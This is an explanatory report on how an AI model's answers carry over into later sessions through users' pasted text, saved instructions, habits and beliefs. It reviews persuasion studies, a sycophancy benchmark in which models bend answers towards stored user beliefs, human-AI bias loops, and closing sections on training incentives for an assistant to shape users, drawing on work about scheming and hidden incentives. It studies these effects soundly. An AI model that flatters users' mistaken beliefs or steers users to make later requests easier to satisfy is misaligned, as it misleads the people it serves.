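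The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were barely more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

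In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, yet people found the model more informative when it argued for the theory.

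The effect depends on the model and its instructions. GPT-4o raised belief by only 4.6 points when the researchers told it to use accurate arguments, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

In both studies, the researchers had told the AI to persuade. The tenant's assistant was only answering a question, so it was probably less forceful. But the tenant had come for an answer and didn't have to give up an existing opinion about the wall to accept one.

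### How long the belief lasts

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that few researchers contact people again after an AI has persuaded them. The best-known exception is Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo rebut each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a group that chatted about something neutral.

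They asked again after ten days and two months and found no significant change from the level right after the chat. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Political opinions faded faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up with people a month after they discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, and in September 2026 they reached 2,782 people from their policy experiments. They also followed up a separate experiment in which an AI had asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

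| Source | What the AI had changed | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory, by 16.8 points | 2 months | No significant loss |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy opinions, by 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% (1.9 points) |
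| Hackenburg and colleagues | Charitable giving, by about 21 pence | About 4.5 months | Not detectable |

The difference between the results for conspiracy theories and for policies may come from what happens after the chat. Someone who learned that a piece of evidence was wrong may never come across it again, while someone with a new view on a policy keeps hearing the other side. The studies also used different models and different people, so this is only a guess.

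Persuasive effects on opinions don't seem to fade at a steady rate. If the effect shrank by about three-fifths every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% after five to ten months. A small part of an assistant's effect on someone's opinions may therefore last a long time. The effect of the human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

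None of these follow-ups tracked a factual error that an AI had introduced. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected such errors straight away, in a second conversation that rebutted each false claim the model had made. With the standard GPT-4o, this lowered belief to 3.2 points below its starting level. The result is encouraging, but the tenant's later sessions can't correct her beliefs this way, because they don't have access to the claims made in Monday's session.

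### From a belief to a question

A person can hold a new belief without acting on it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. The posts improved a good deal when the model had argued against a conspiracy theory, but hardly changed when it had argued for one, even though participants then reported believing the theory more. Participants may have been reluctant to repeat a shaky idea in public. People may be less careful when they ask an assistant a question, because the question is private.

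*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest to a record of repeated questioning. In this dataset, each person discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation, and each person was randomly assigned one of four models. Researchers could use it to check whether claims from the first week's answers appear as assumptions in the second week's messages. But people had to stay on their topic, so the dataset can't show whether a belief would have led them to ask about something else.

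Some questions also reveal a belief more openly than others. "Why is my condensation worse in winter?" includes the diagnosis, so a careful assistant could ask how the tenant knows it's condensation. Friday's question about a dehumidifier doesn't include the diagnosis, and plenty of people want a dehumidifier for good reasons.

### Whether a fresh session goes along

Models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user when the evidence doesn't support her. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a belief from earlier sessions triggers sycophancy. The researchers gave 18 models a list of stored memories about a made-up user, including a belief or a personal trait, followed by a neutral question that the model was supposed to answer from the facts. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it bent towards the user's beliefs, and a score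 of 3 or more counted as a failure.

The median model failed on 97.8% of the 200 cases when a case counted as failed if any of three answers failed. With a single answer per case, the median was about 87%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 36% of the time on a single answer and 59% on the stricter count. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 76% and 87.5% of the time, respectively. Models deferred about equally often to a stated opinion, to the user's sense of who they were, and to a claim of expertise.

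The researchers used a search program that varied the memories and questions and favoured combinations that made three test models fail. They then checked the best candidates on three other models. People reviewed every case for realism, but because the search favoured failures, the results don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a sycophantic answer. The scoring is also imperfect, since the judge agreed with a human on 78% of pass-or-fail decisions in a sample of 50.

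Two controls show that the memories caused most of the failures. When the researchers removed the memories from five of the models, the average failure rate was about 30%. Some of those failures may be coincidental, because the judge could still see the beliefs and may have marked down answers that happened to match them. In a smaller test on 50 cases, the researchers swapped in memories from other cases, and the models' failure rates fell to between 6% and 42%.

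The tenant has memory switched off, but she has written in her custom instructions that the flat has a condensation problem. The model therefore receives this belief much as it would from a stored memory. Naming the diagnosis in a question may have a similar effect, although Pulipaka and colleagues kept the beliefs out of their questions.

The assistant can go along with the mistake behind Friday's question without being sycophantic, just by answering what she asked. Even a model that never flattered anyone would probably recommend a dehumidifier. To catch the mistake, it would have to ask why she wants one.

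An agreeable answer may also make the user readier to believe the next one. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic replies were common across leading AI models and could increase people's trust in them and dependence on them. (Whether training on users' approval encourages such replies is a separate question.)

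### Bias that grows with repeated contact

The experiments so far have measured one conversation at a time. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied what happens when someone encounters the same slant repeatedly.

The researchers first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it labelled the groups "more sad" 65.3% of the time. Programs like this exaggerate a bias when the data are noisy, because favouring the more common answer makes them right more often. When the researchers trained it on random answers with a three-point bias towards "more sad", it labelled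 every group "more sad".

A new group of 50 people then worked alongside the biased program, judging each set of faces before they saw the program's answer. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Since they answered first, they can't have been copying. They had picked up the program's bias and were applying it to faces the program had not yet judged, much as the tenant applies Monday's diagnosis to a question that didn't come up in Monday's session.

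People who worked alongside other people showed no such drift. People changed their answer 32.7% of the time when they disagreed with the program and 11.3% of the time when they disagreed with a person. How the answers were labeled accounted for much of this difference. People who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI changed theirs 31.8% of the time.

In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Each person worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one whose estimates were too high and one whose errors were random. The accurate algorithm improved people's judgement by about as much as the biased one distorted it. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated how much the biased one had affected their judgement.

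In the face experiment, bias passed from one group of people to a program and then to a different group, but nobody retrained the program on the second group's answers, so their bias didn't feed back into it. The experiment also had no days between sessions, and the program didn't converse. It shows that a small bias can build up in someone who keeps consulting the same source, which is one part of the tenant's situation.

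### A model of the closed loop

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out what happens mathematically when the circle does close. In their model, one assistant and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each has some evidence and also hears what the other side believes. Confidence is measured as precision, the reciprocal of the variance, so someone with twice the confidence behaves as if she had twice as much evidence. At each step:

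assistant's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × (all the users' confidence, added up)

each user's confidence = her own evidence + λ₂ × (the assistant's confidence)

The confidence on the right-hand side comes from the previous step. The trust weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each party believes the other. At 0, a party ignores the other's belief, and at 1 it gives that belief the same weight as its own.

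The assistant's confidence already includes what the users believed a step earlier, but the users treat it as independent. Each user therefore double-counts her own evidence when it comes back to her through the assistant.

The assistant's line doesn't include its earlier confidence, because the model sets the assistant's weight on itself to zero. Apart from its own evidence, the assistant can recover a past conclusion only from users who still believe it. This matches a stateless assistant that remembers only through its users. The model also gives users a weight of zero on their own past conclusions, which is less realistic. A user who stopped consulting the assistant would fall back to her own evidence at the next step, whereas real people keep some of what they heard months earlier.

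Whether the loop runs away depends on how much confidence comes back from each round trip. Let *N* be the number of users plus the assistant, so that there are *N* − 1 users. If every user becomes one unit more confident, the assistant gains (*N* − 1)λ₁, and each user then gains (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold is therefore

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below it, each round trip adds less than the one before, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth as evidence comes in. Above it, each round trip adds more, so early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimates then have no chance of settling on the truth. With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. They caution that the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows.

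They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played users with opinions on a topic. These users repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy whose only information was the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulated users had no new facts to learn, so convergence was more likely than it would be among real people.

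### What the WildChat logs show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in WildChat, the logs of real chats that Zhu and colleagues used to study phrasing. They extracted the ideas in people's messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity by picking two ideas at random and finding the smallest branch that contained both. If the branch is usually large, people are writing about many unrelated things. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

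The diversity of these ideas fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers counted ideas of every kind, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more things, which would counteract the loop. Users may also have divided their tasks between the two models, although the researchers doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political ideas.

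Qiu and colleagues then checked the three dates on which WildChat switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three. For the most active 1% of users, they estimated the effect of new versions in six ways. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what causes the drops.

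We would learn little about the tenant even from a firm result. The proposed loop runs through training, because newer versions learn from newer human data. It involves many people at once and would work even if nobody brought anything back to a later chat.

### One user and one assistant

The same arithmetic can describe a single person's sessions if λ₁ is redefined. Qiu and colleagues use it for how strongly a model learns from its users' preferences in training. The model doesn't train on the tenant's preferences between Monday and Friday, so here λ₁ is how far a fresh session adopts the belief behind her question. They did not test this extension.

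With one user and one assistant, *N* is 2, and the threshold becomes λ₁λ₂ = 1. Runaway feedback can't occur if both weights are below 1, because it would require at least one side to trust the other more than its own evidence.

The loop can still make her far too confident. Suppose she has one unit of evidence, made up of what she saw on the wall and Monday's answer, counted once. The assistant knows nothing about the wall except what she brings, and nobody inspects it again. With both weights at 0.9, a fresh session takes up 0.9 units from her question. She credits 0.9 of that, so the first round trip adds 0.81. The next adds 0.81 of 0.81, and so on:

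1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

After five round trips, her confidence is already 3.8 times what the evidence warrants, and it eventually settles at about 5.3 times. Her estimate doesn't change. If she first thought the wall would take 30 days to dry, give or take 10, she would still say 30 days, but give or take about 4.

The result depends heavily on the weights.

| Both trust weights | Confidence compared with the evidence |
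|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 50 times |

Nobody seems to have measured either trust weight in ordinary use. PersistBench's failure rates and the rates at which people changed their answers in Glickman and Sharot's experiments show that each side defers to the other, but neither kind of rate is a trust weight.

Overconfidence does the most harm when better information arrives. Suppose a builder tells the tenant that the wall will take 90 days to dry, and his estimate is as good as her original evidence. She should move halfway, to 60 days. But she counts 5.3 units of evidence for her old figure and only one for his, so she moves about a sixth of the way, to 40 days. As she keeps consulting the assistant, the builder's estimate enters the loop too. After five more round trips she reaches about 55 days, and eventually 60.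 Below the threshold, then, the loop delays a correction but doesn't prevent it, though she may have bought the dehumidifier by the time she reaches the right figure.

Forgetting weakens the loop. If a month passed between sessions and the tenant kept 39% of what the assistant had given her, roughly the share people kept of changes in their political opinions, her confidence would settle at 1.5 times what the evidence warrants instead of 5.3 times. If she kept 14%, it would settle at 1.1 times. These figures are rough because the follow-ups measured changes in opinion, not confidence. They suggest that the effect is strongest when someone asks about the same thing several times within a few days, as people with a damp wall tend to do.

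### True beliefs, checking and doubt

The loop carries true beliefs as well as false ones. If the wall does have condensation, Friday's question is a good one, and the assistant is right to answer it without reopening the diagnosis. People routinely rely on having their assumptions accepted, since they could hardly ask anything if they had to defend each one first. The harm depends on how often the assistant's first answer is wrong and how serious the consequences of acting on it are.

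Some of the strongest evidence for lasting influence comes from cases where the AI was right. The Science Media Centre reports on conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and a check of a sample of its arguments found 99% of them true. The conversations also slightly lowered people's belief in other conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm made more accurate estimates before they saw its answer, and they kept improving over successive blocks.

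People don't accept everything an AI tells them. Even with the biased program, Glickman and Sharot's participants kept their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements. When people judged the faces on their own, their initial tendency to answer "more sad" largely disappeared after the first block. Trust also depends on what people think of the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

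The tenant can also check Monday's answer by watching the wall. If the patch keeps spreading after three weeks with a dehumidifier, she may ask why it gets worse whenever it rains. She would still be assuming that a dehumidifier ought to have worked. But she would also be mentioning the rain, which she left out of Friday's question, so the assistant would have reason to suspect the gutter, even in a new session.

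## How much carries over, and how to measure it

The tenant's pasted answer, her saved instructions and her belief about the wall can affect a new session only by changing what she supplies to it. This limits how much of Monday's answer can reach Friday's session by any route. A rough upper limit is easy to calculate, but measuring how much actually carries over takes experiments, and researchers have run only parts of them.

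### The prompt as a bottleneck

Write O₁ for the assistant's answer in one session, P₂ for the prompt that opens the next session and O₂ for the answer to that prompt. P₂ covers everything the model receives at that point, so custom instructions and pasted text count along with what the user types. Monday's answer can then affect Friday's only through a chain:

O₁ → P₂ → O₂

An experiment can separate this path from the effects of having the same model and the same user by holding fixed the model, M, and the user's prior state, U₀. The prior state is everything she knew, wanted and had saved before Monday's answer arrived, including the question she had just typed. O₁ can still vary because the model makes random choices as it writes, so it might have blamed the gutter on another run.

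Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the assistant was equally likely to blame condensation or the gutter on Monday. If Friday's question always reveals which it was, the question carries one bit about the diagnosis. If she would have asked the same thing either way, it carries none. The ceiling is

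I(O₁; O₂ | M, U₀) ≤ I(O₁; P₂ | M, U₀)

where the terms after the bar are the ones we hold fixed. To see why it holds, imagine someone trying to work out Monday's answer from Friday's session. If they already have Friday's prompt, Friday's answer gives them no further help, because it depends only on the prompt, the model and fresh random choices. Having the answer alone can't be better than having both.

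The ceiling would fail if information could bypass the prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists three places where a chat product can hold information: the weights, the current context, and outside stores such as logs and profiles. Holding M fixed rules out the weights. An outside store matters only when the product inserts text from it, and that text is part of P₂. With memory on, the ceiling still holds, but it covers the product's memory as well as the user channel.

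It also covers only the first answer of the new session. Each later message from the tenant can bring in more of Monday's answer, which raises the ceiling by the amount added.

The same reasoning applies to a chain of handoff notes. If each writer sees only the previous note, a later note can't contain more information about the first session than an earlier one, unless the user adds some from memory or a saved transcript. Asking repeatedly about the wall can't create information about it either, even if the tenant grows more confident, as happens in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model.

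### How many bits each route can carry

To convert text into bits, we need to know how predictable it is. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his result as between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Language models now make these predictions, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average of about 3.7 bits per token, which is consistent with one bit per character.

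The number of bits per character depends on how much text comes before. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that characters keep getting easier to predict as a model reads more of a text, out to about 10,000 characters. On one interpretation of the results, the underlying rate is less than half a bit per character. Short instructions give a model much less context, so one bit per character is a reasonable round estimate for them.

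ChatGPT's custom instructions can hold 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. If ordinary English carries one bit per character, the instructions carry at most about 1,500 or 5,000 bits, and a pasted answer of 400 words, or about 2,400 characters, carries about 2,400 bits. A string of 1,500 characters picked at random from the 93 that Scheibner and colleagues used could carry about 9,800 bits.

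The tenant's installed instructions probably carry far less than 1,500 bits. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that text written by models compresses further than text written by people, so instructions drafted by an assistant should carry fewer bits than instructions of the same length that she wrote herself. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text from real chats to about 1.4 bits per token, or roughly a third of a bit per character, using a model they had adapted to each topic. At that rate, 1,500 characters hold about 500 bits.

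Much of that didn't come from the assistant. The line about her single-glazed windows repeats what she told it, so it belongs to U₀ and adds nothing to the mutual information. An instruction the model would have followed anyway has very little effect on the next session. "Keep answers short" does count, because the assistant's draft turned the word limit for one letter into a general rule.

A habit carries much less information. If Monday's answer led the tenant to settle on one of 16 equally likely phrasings, that choice carries 4 bits, since 2⁴ is 16. This may be an overestimate, because Zhu and colleagues found that people's ways of asking settle early, so she may never try as many as 16. A choice among four would carry 2 bits. Her choice also partly reflects habits she had before she used an assistant.

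We can estimate this kind of carry-over from one published experiment, a picture game run by Yakura and colleagues. The chatbot randomly used one of two synonyms, so perfect carry-over of its choice would have been one bit. If both words were equally common beforehand, their shares after the break (58% for the chatbot's word, 23% for the other) imply a carry-over of about 0.11 bits per description.

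### Why bits mislead

Bits measure how many possibilities a message can distinguish, not how much depends on the distinction. The choice between "condensation" and "gutter" is one bit, but it decides whether the tenant buys a dehumidifier or calls a roofer. A pasted answer of 2,400 bits may change nothing if the user only wants its spelling corrected.

Mutual information estimates can also be near zero when the earlier answer mattered a great deal. Suppose the model blames condensation in 99 runs out of 100. The diagnosis then hardly varies, so Friday's question can carry at most 0.08 bits of information about it. But the tenant is still shopping for a dehumidifier because of what she read on Monday. Continuity depends on what would have happened after a different answer, even an unlikely one, whereas mutual information gives unlikely answers very little weight.

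Rinberg and colleagues show that a very small message can have a large effect. They had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt a problem and then ask the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which could see the correct solution, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The ten replies totaled 10 bits, while a full written answer would have taken thousands by their count. On problems that Haiku had got wrong but a stronger model could solve, the replies led Haiku to a correct answer in 23% to 72% of cases on the easier problem sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

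However, much of the improvement came from Haiku taking another look at its own work rather than from those 10 bits. When Haiku answered its own questions, and so received no outside information, it still fixed 19.1% of its mistakes on a set of school maths problems, compared with 23.3% when Opus replied. It did better alone on a set of competition maths problems, though the numbers there were small. In 31% of the successful corrections with Opus, Opus had answered "yes" to every question.

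If the tenant pastes in Monday's diagnosis on Friday and the assistant now mentions the gutter, the idea may have come from Monday's text, or the model may have done better on a second attempt. A test of carry-over therefore needs two comparisons, one in which the user brings back nothing and one in which she brings back something different.

### How long carried text lasts

Suppose that after each session containing a piece of text, the user supplies it again in the next one with probability *r*, and that once she drops it, it never returns. The chance that it reaches at least one further session is *r*, the chance that it reaches at least two is *r*², and so on. Adding these chances gives the average number of further sessions:

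*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 the average is 1, at 0.9 it is 9, and at 0.99 it is 99, so small differences in *r* matter most when *r* is already high. Individual texts also vary widely around the average. At *r* = 0.9, one text in ten goes no further, about half stop within six sessions, and about one in eight reaches 20 or more.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for ordinary users, and an average would be a poor guide. If half of all texts have an *r* of 0.5 and half have 0.9, they reach five further sessions on average. Putting the average *r* of 0.7 into the formula gives only 2.3. Counting how many sessions each text reaches would be better.

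A note may lose details while users are still passing it on. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a restriction survived 65.8% of handoffs between agents when a deadline came first. If every handoff were like that and *r* were 0.9, the note would reach nine further sessions on average, but the restriction would reach only about 1.5.

A saved prompt breaks the formula's assumption, because the user can leave it unused for months and then paste it again. Suppose the tenant uses her surveyor prompt in one session out of ten and has a 1% chance of deleting or losing it in each session. She will use it about ten more times. If an unused prompt were gone for good, *r* would be 0.1 and the prompt would hardly ever reach another session. Installed instructions last even longer, because the product supplies them until someone changes or removes them. Chakrabarti estimates that about three-quarters of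 the rules in coding agents' instruction files are never deleted, so for those rules *r* is 1 and they last as long as the project does.

The formula counts sessions, so the time depends on how often someone starts a new chat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the histories of 300 regular ChatGPT users, who averaged about 461 conversations over 714 days. At that rate, nine sessions would take about two weeks. Someone who opens a chat once a month would take most of a year, and the product would probably be running a different model by then.

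### Swapping the earlier answer

The most direct test of continuity is to change the earlier answer and see whether later sessions differ. The model's part of the chain is easy to test because a new chat contains nothing from earlier sessions. A researcher can take the tenant's Tuesday message, swap the pasted diagnosis for another, and compare the resulting letters. Huang and colleagues came closest to this when they removed or replaced a model's earlier answers, but only within single conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues did something similar with stored memories.

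The tenant's part is harder to measure, because researchers have to assign answers to people at random. Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned image generators and watched how people's prompts changed over the next few minutes. The persuasion experiments randomly assigned arguments and measured opinions up to several months later. None of these studies let people return to an empty chat days later with a question of their own.

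A full test could recruit 300 people with damp walls and give them all the same sound advice, listing condensation first for half of them and leaks first for the other half. For the next month, with the assistant's memory off, the researchers would record each person's new chats. Suppose 40% of the condensation-first group asked about dehumidifiers, against 25% of the other group. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The order of the advice would carry only about 0.02 bits per person into the new chats, but it would change what about one person in seven asked for.

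The researchers could then run everyone's opening prompts through the same model several times and measure how much the answers differ between the groups. This would test the whole chain from O₁ to O₂. A third group, given no earlier advice, would show what people ask when they have nothing to carry over.

A company could learn something similar without changing any answers. Its models already give different answers by chance to people who ask the same thing, so it could compare what those people ask later. It would need many users with almost identical first questions, and it would have to exclude users who have memory turned on. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

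### Matching answers against later prompts

Researchers outside the AI companies could check public logs for wording from an assistant's answer that reappears in the opening prompts of the same user's later sessions. This requires logs that follow one person across many sessions, and few public logs do. Karnam and colleagues report that in the largest release of WildChat, nearly 95% of about 2.6 million users have only one conversation. Just 837 have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

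Even those 837 may not be individual people. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that identifying users by their scrambled internet addresses can split one person who changes devices into several users and merge people who share a network into one. They dropped 3,099 addresses that looked shared or had too many conversations, which removed about 677,000 conversations. WildChat also contains automated requests, and a program that reuses a template would look like a person who repeatedly pastes in the same text.

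Better records exist, but other researchers can't freely use them. The Copilot logs that Hicke and Tomlinson studied are private. Participants in a study by Karnam and colleagues used their rights under European data-protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the researchers. The histories contain 138,231 conversations, but the team doesn't share them with third parties and plans to delete them within three years of finishing the research.

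Researchers also need to rule out coincidental matches. If the tenant's opening prompt on Friday shares ten words with Monday's answer, both may be quoting a standard phrase about ventilation, or the answer may have repeated words from her question. A researcher could exclude any wording she had typed on Monday, then compare her Friday prompt with answers that strangers got to similar questions. Her prompts from before Monday provide another check, since she couldn't have copied from an answer that didn't exist yet. If they match Monday's answer as often as her later prompts do, the matches aren't evidence of carry-over.

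Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this. Zhu and colleagues compared users' prompts with the same users' earlier prompts, not with the assistant's answers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports the behaviour only incidentally. The researchers coded real chats in which people mentioned an earlier session as if the model could remember it, and excluded cases where the user had pasted the lost conversation back in, because that suggested the user knew the model needed it.

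The retained cases show that users sometimes supply only part of what the model needs. One user pasted in a script and described it as code "that you and i were working on earlier". When the model gave a generic description of the script, the user objected and added context about where they had been working. Another user in effect asked the assistant to redo a problem it had "previously" solved, but didn't include the problem. A search for wording shared between sessions might find the script but would find nothing in the second case, although the earlier session had clearly led to the request.

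Karnam and colleagues measured a related effect within conversations. They had GPT-4o label each exchange and found that in 18.3% of exchanges, users followed a direction the model had proposed. In another 24.6%, users ignored the model's suggestion. The same labelling could be used to measure how often users open a new conversation by taking up a suggestion from an earlier one. It would catch paraphrases that a word-for-word search misses, but it would still miss Friday's dehumidifier question if Monday's answer had given the diagnosis without suggesting anything.

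### Comparing with explicit memory

Explicit memory is a useful comparison because software keeps a record of what it stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined part of the same donated data and found that ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of 80 participants during 1,058 conversations. No comparable record exists of what users save for themselves.

To compare the two, researchers could turn memory on for a random half of a group of users and off for the rest, then run a swap test in each half. The earlier answer would affect later sessions through the user in both halves, and also through software in the half with memory on. The difference between the halves would show how much explicit memory adds. No published study seems to have done this with people using an assistant over several weeks.

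The result would need careful interpretation, because people adjust to the memory setting. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant accepted having to re-instruct the assistant in every new session so that it wouldn't save anything. Another didn't "want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see". With memory off, people like these supply more text themselves, so the difference between the halves would understate how much explicit memory carries. These two people repeat facts about themselves, which come from U₀. People may be less inclined to repeat an assistant's earlier advice, since they can easily ask for it again.

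### The routes side by side

The table compares the four main routes, using one bit per character for text.

| Route | Capacity | Accuracy | Duration | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting an answer again | About 2,400 bits for 400 words | Exact wording, but often without the question or the caveats | One session for each paste | Yes, before she sends it |
| Standing text | About 1,500 bits, or 5,000 on most paid ChatGPT plans | Exact once installed, though the draft may contain wrong guesses | Until someone changes it | Yes, if she opens the file or settings page |
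| Habit | A few bits | Keeps the form of a request and loses its content | Possibly months | Only by comparing her old prompts |
| Belief | One bit for a yes-or-no belief, more with details | Keeps the conclusion and often loses the doubts | Days to months, usually fading | Partly, since she may forget where it came from |

Capacity is a poor guide to which route matters most. A habit of asking for short answers affects every chat a little, while a wrong belief about the wall may affect three chats and cost hundreds of pounds. Standing text can carry a lot and lasts a long time, and it is also the easiest to check, at least in principle. A belief is small and hard to trace, but events can correct it. If the wall stays damp, the user has a reason to doubt the belief, but a line in a settings page will still be there.

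A user can read a text and still miss information that a model could take from it. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows that models can be made to carry state in text that someone later feeds back to them, which the paper calls implicit memory. It does not claim that today's models do this unprompted.

### Information, goals and character

Later sessions can resemble earlier ones in the assistant's knowledge, goals or style. Any of these can carry over without the others, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

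Continuity of information means a later session can use something specific from an earlier answer. The Tuesday letter is an example, because the model could read the diagnosis. A researcher can test for this continuity by asking the model in the later session about a detail that appeared only in the earlier answer, such as the recommended order for checking the windows. The ceiling on mutual information applies most naturally to this kind of continuity.

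Character is how the assistant sounds and behaves, and most of it comes from the weights. An assistant that is polite and fond of bullet points on Monday will probably be the same on Friday without any help from the user. Gladys, the tenant's gruff surveyor, can reappear even if no facts about the damp patch carry over. A test of character should therefore compare the tenant's Gladys with the one a stranger gets from the same saved sentence.

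Continuity of goals means that a later session works towards the same end as an earlier one. If the tenant's instructions include "help me get the wall repaired before winter", a new session may pursue the repair even if it has no information about earlier attempts. Information can also carry over without the goal. If she pastes in Monday's diagnosis and asks for the best arguments against it, the new session has all the facts but works towards the opposite end. A researcher could test whether the goal carries over by having people ask an open question, such as what to do about the flat this weekend, and checking whether the answer continues the earlier plan.

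Perrier and Bennett point out that a model won't recall its earlier commitments unless the user puts them back into the conversation. If Monday's assistant had offered to help the tenant chase her landlord, nothing on Friday would prompt it to ask whether he had replied. In ordinary use, the user is usually the one who remembers the goal and decides each time whether to pursue it and how much of it to mention.

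## Whether training rewards an assistant for influencing the next session

An assistant's answer can change later sessions even if training never rewarded the model for changing them. Suppose a tenant gets a diagnosis from the assistant on Monday, which leads her to return on Friday to ask about dehumidifiers. Her return affects training only if it raises the score of Monday's answer, which would make the model more likely to write answers that bring people back. It has no effect on training if the company scored the answer on Monday and never changed the score. Similarly, a doctor's wrong diagnosis can lead to extra appointments at any clinic, but the problem is worse if the clinic pays doctors a bonus for each appointment.

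If training rewarded an assistant for influencing the next session, it would steadily push the model towards whatever effects on users increased that reward. Without that reward, an answer's later effects are side effects, which training doesn't push in any particular direction.

### Which consequences count

Whether training rewards an assistant for influencing the next session depends on the length of Carlsmith's incentivized episode, not on what designers call an episode. Under the definition in *Scheming AIs*, a consequence counts only if it influences a later update to the weights. If training runs from January to July, nothing after July can count, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, and it may be as short as a single answer.

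Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that can, each day, either take one point for itself or leave ten points for the next day's agent. Policy gradients, a basic family of reinforcement learning methods, favour taking the one point, even though an agent that always leaves the ten earns more overall. If the previous day's agent left the ten points, today's agent chooses between 10 points and 11, and otherwise it chooses between 0 and 1. Taking the point earns more that day in both cases, and the update doesn't credit the previous day's decision to leave the ten. Carlsmith admits to some confusion about the details and recommends testing each training method by experiment.

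The tenant's sessions work the same way if the company scores each answer separately. If Monday's answer makes her easier to please on Friday, only Friday's answer gets the credit.

### How an outer loop exposed the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) were, as far as they knew, the first to study this problem, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They begin with a news recommender whose owners judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by predicting more accurately, or by changing its readers so that their clicks become easier to predict. An assistant's inputs are largely what its users type, so it could similarly score better by making their later requests easier to satisfy.

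The researchers call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner doesn't pick it up. They wanted to know which training methods keep such an incentive hidden. Their main test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

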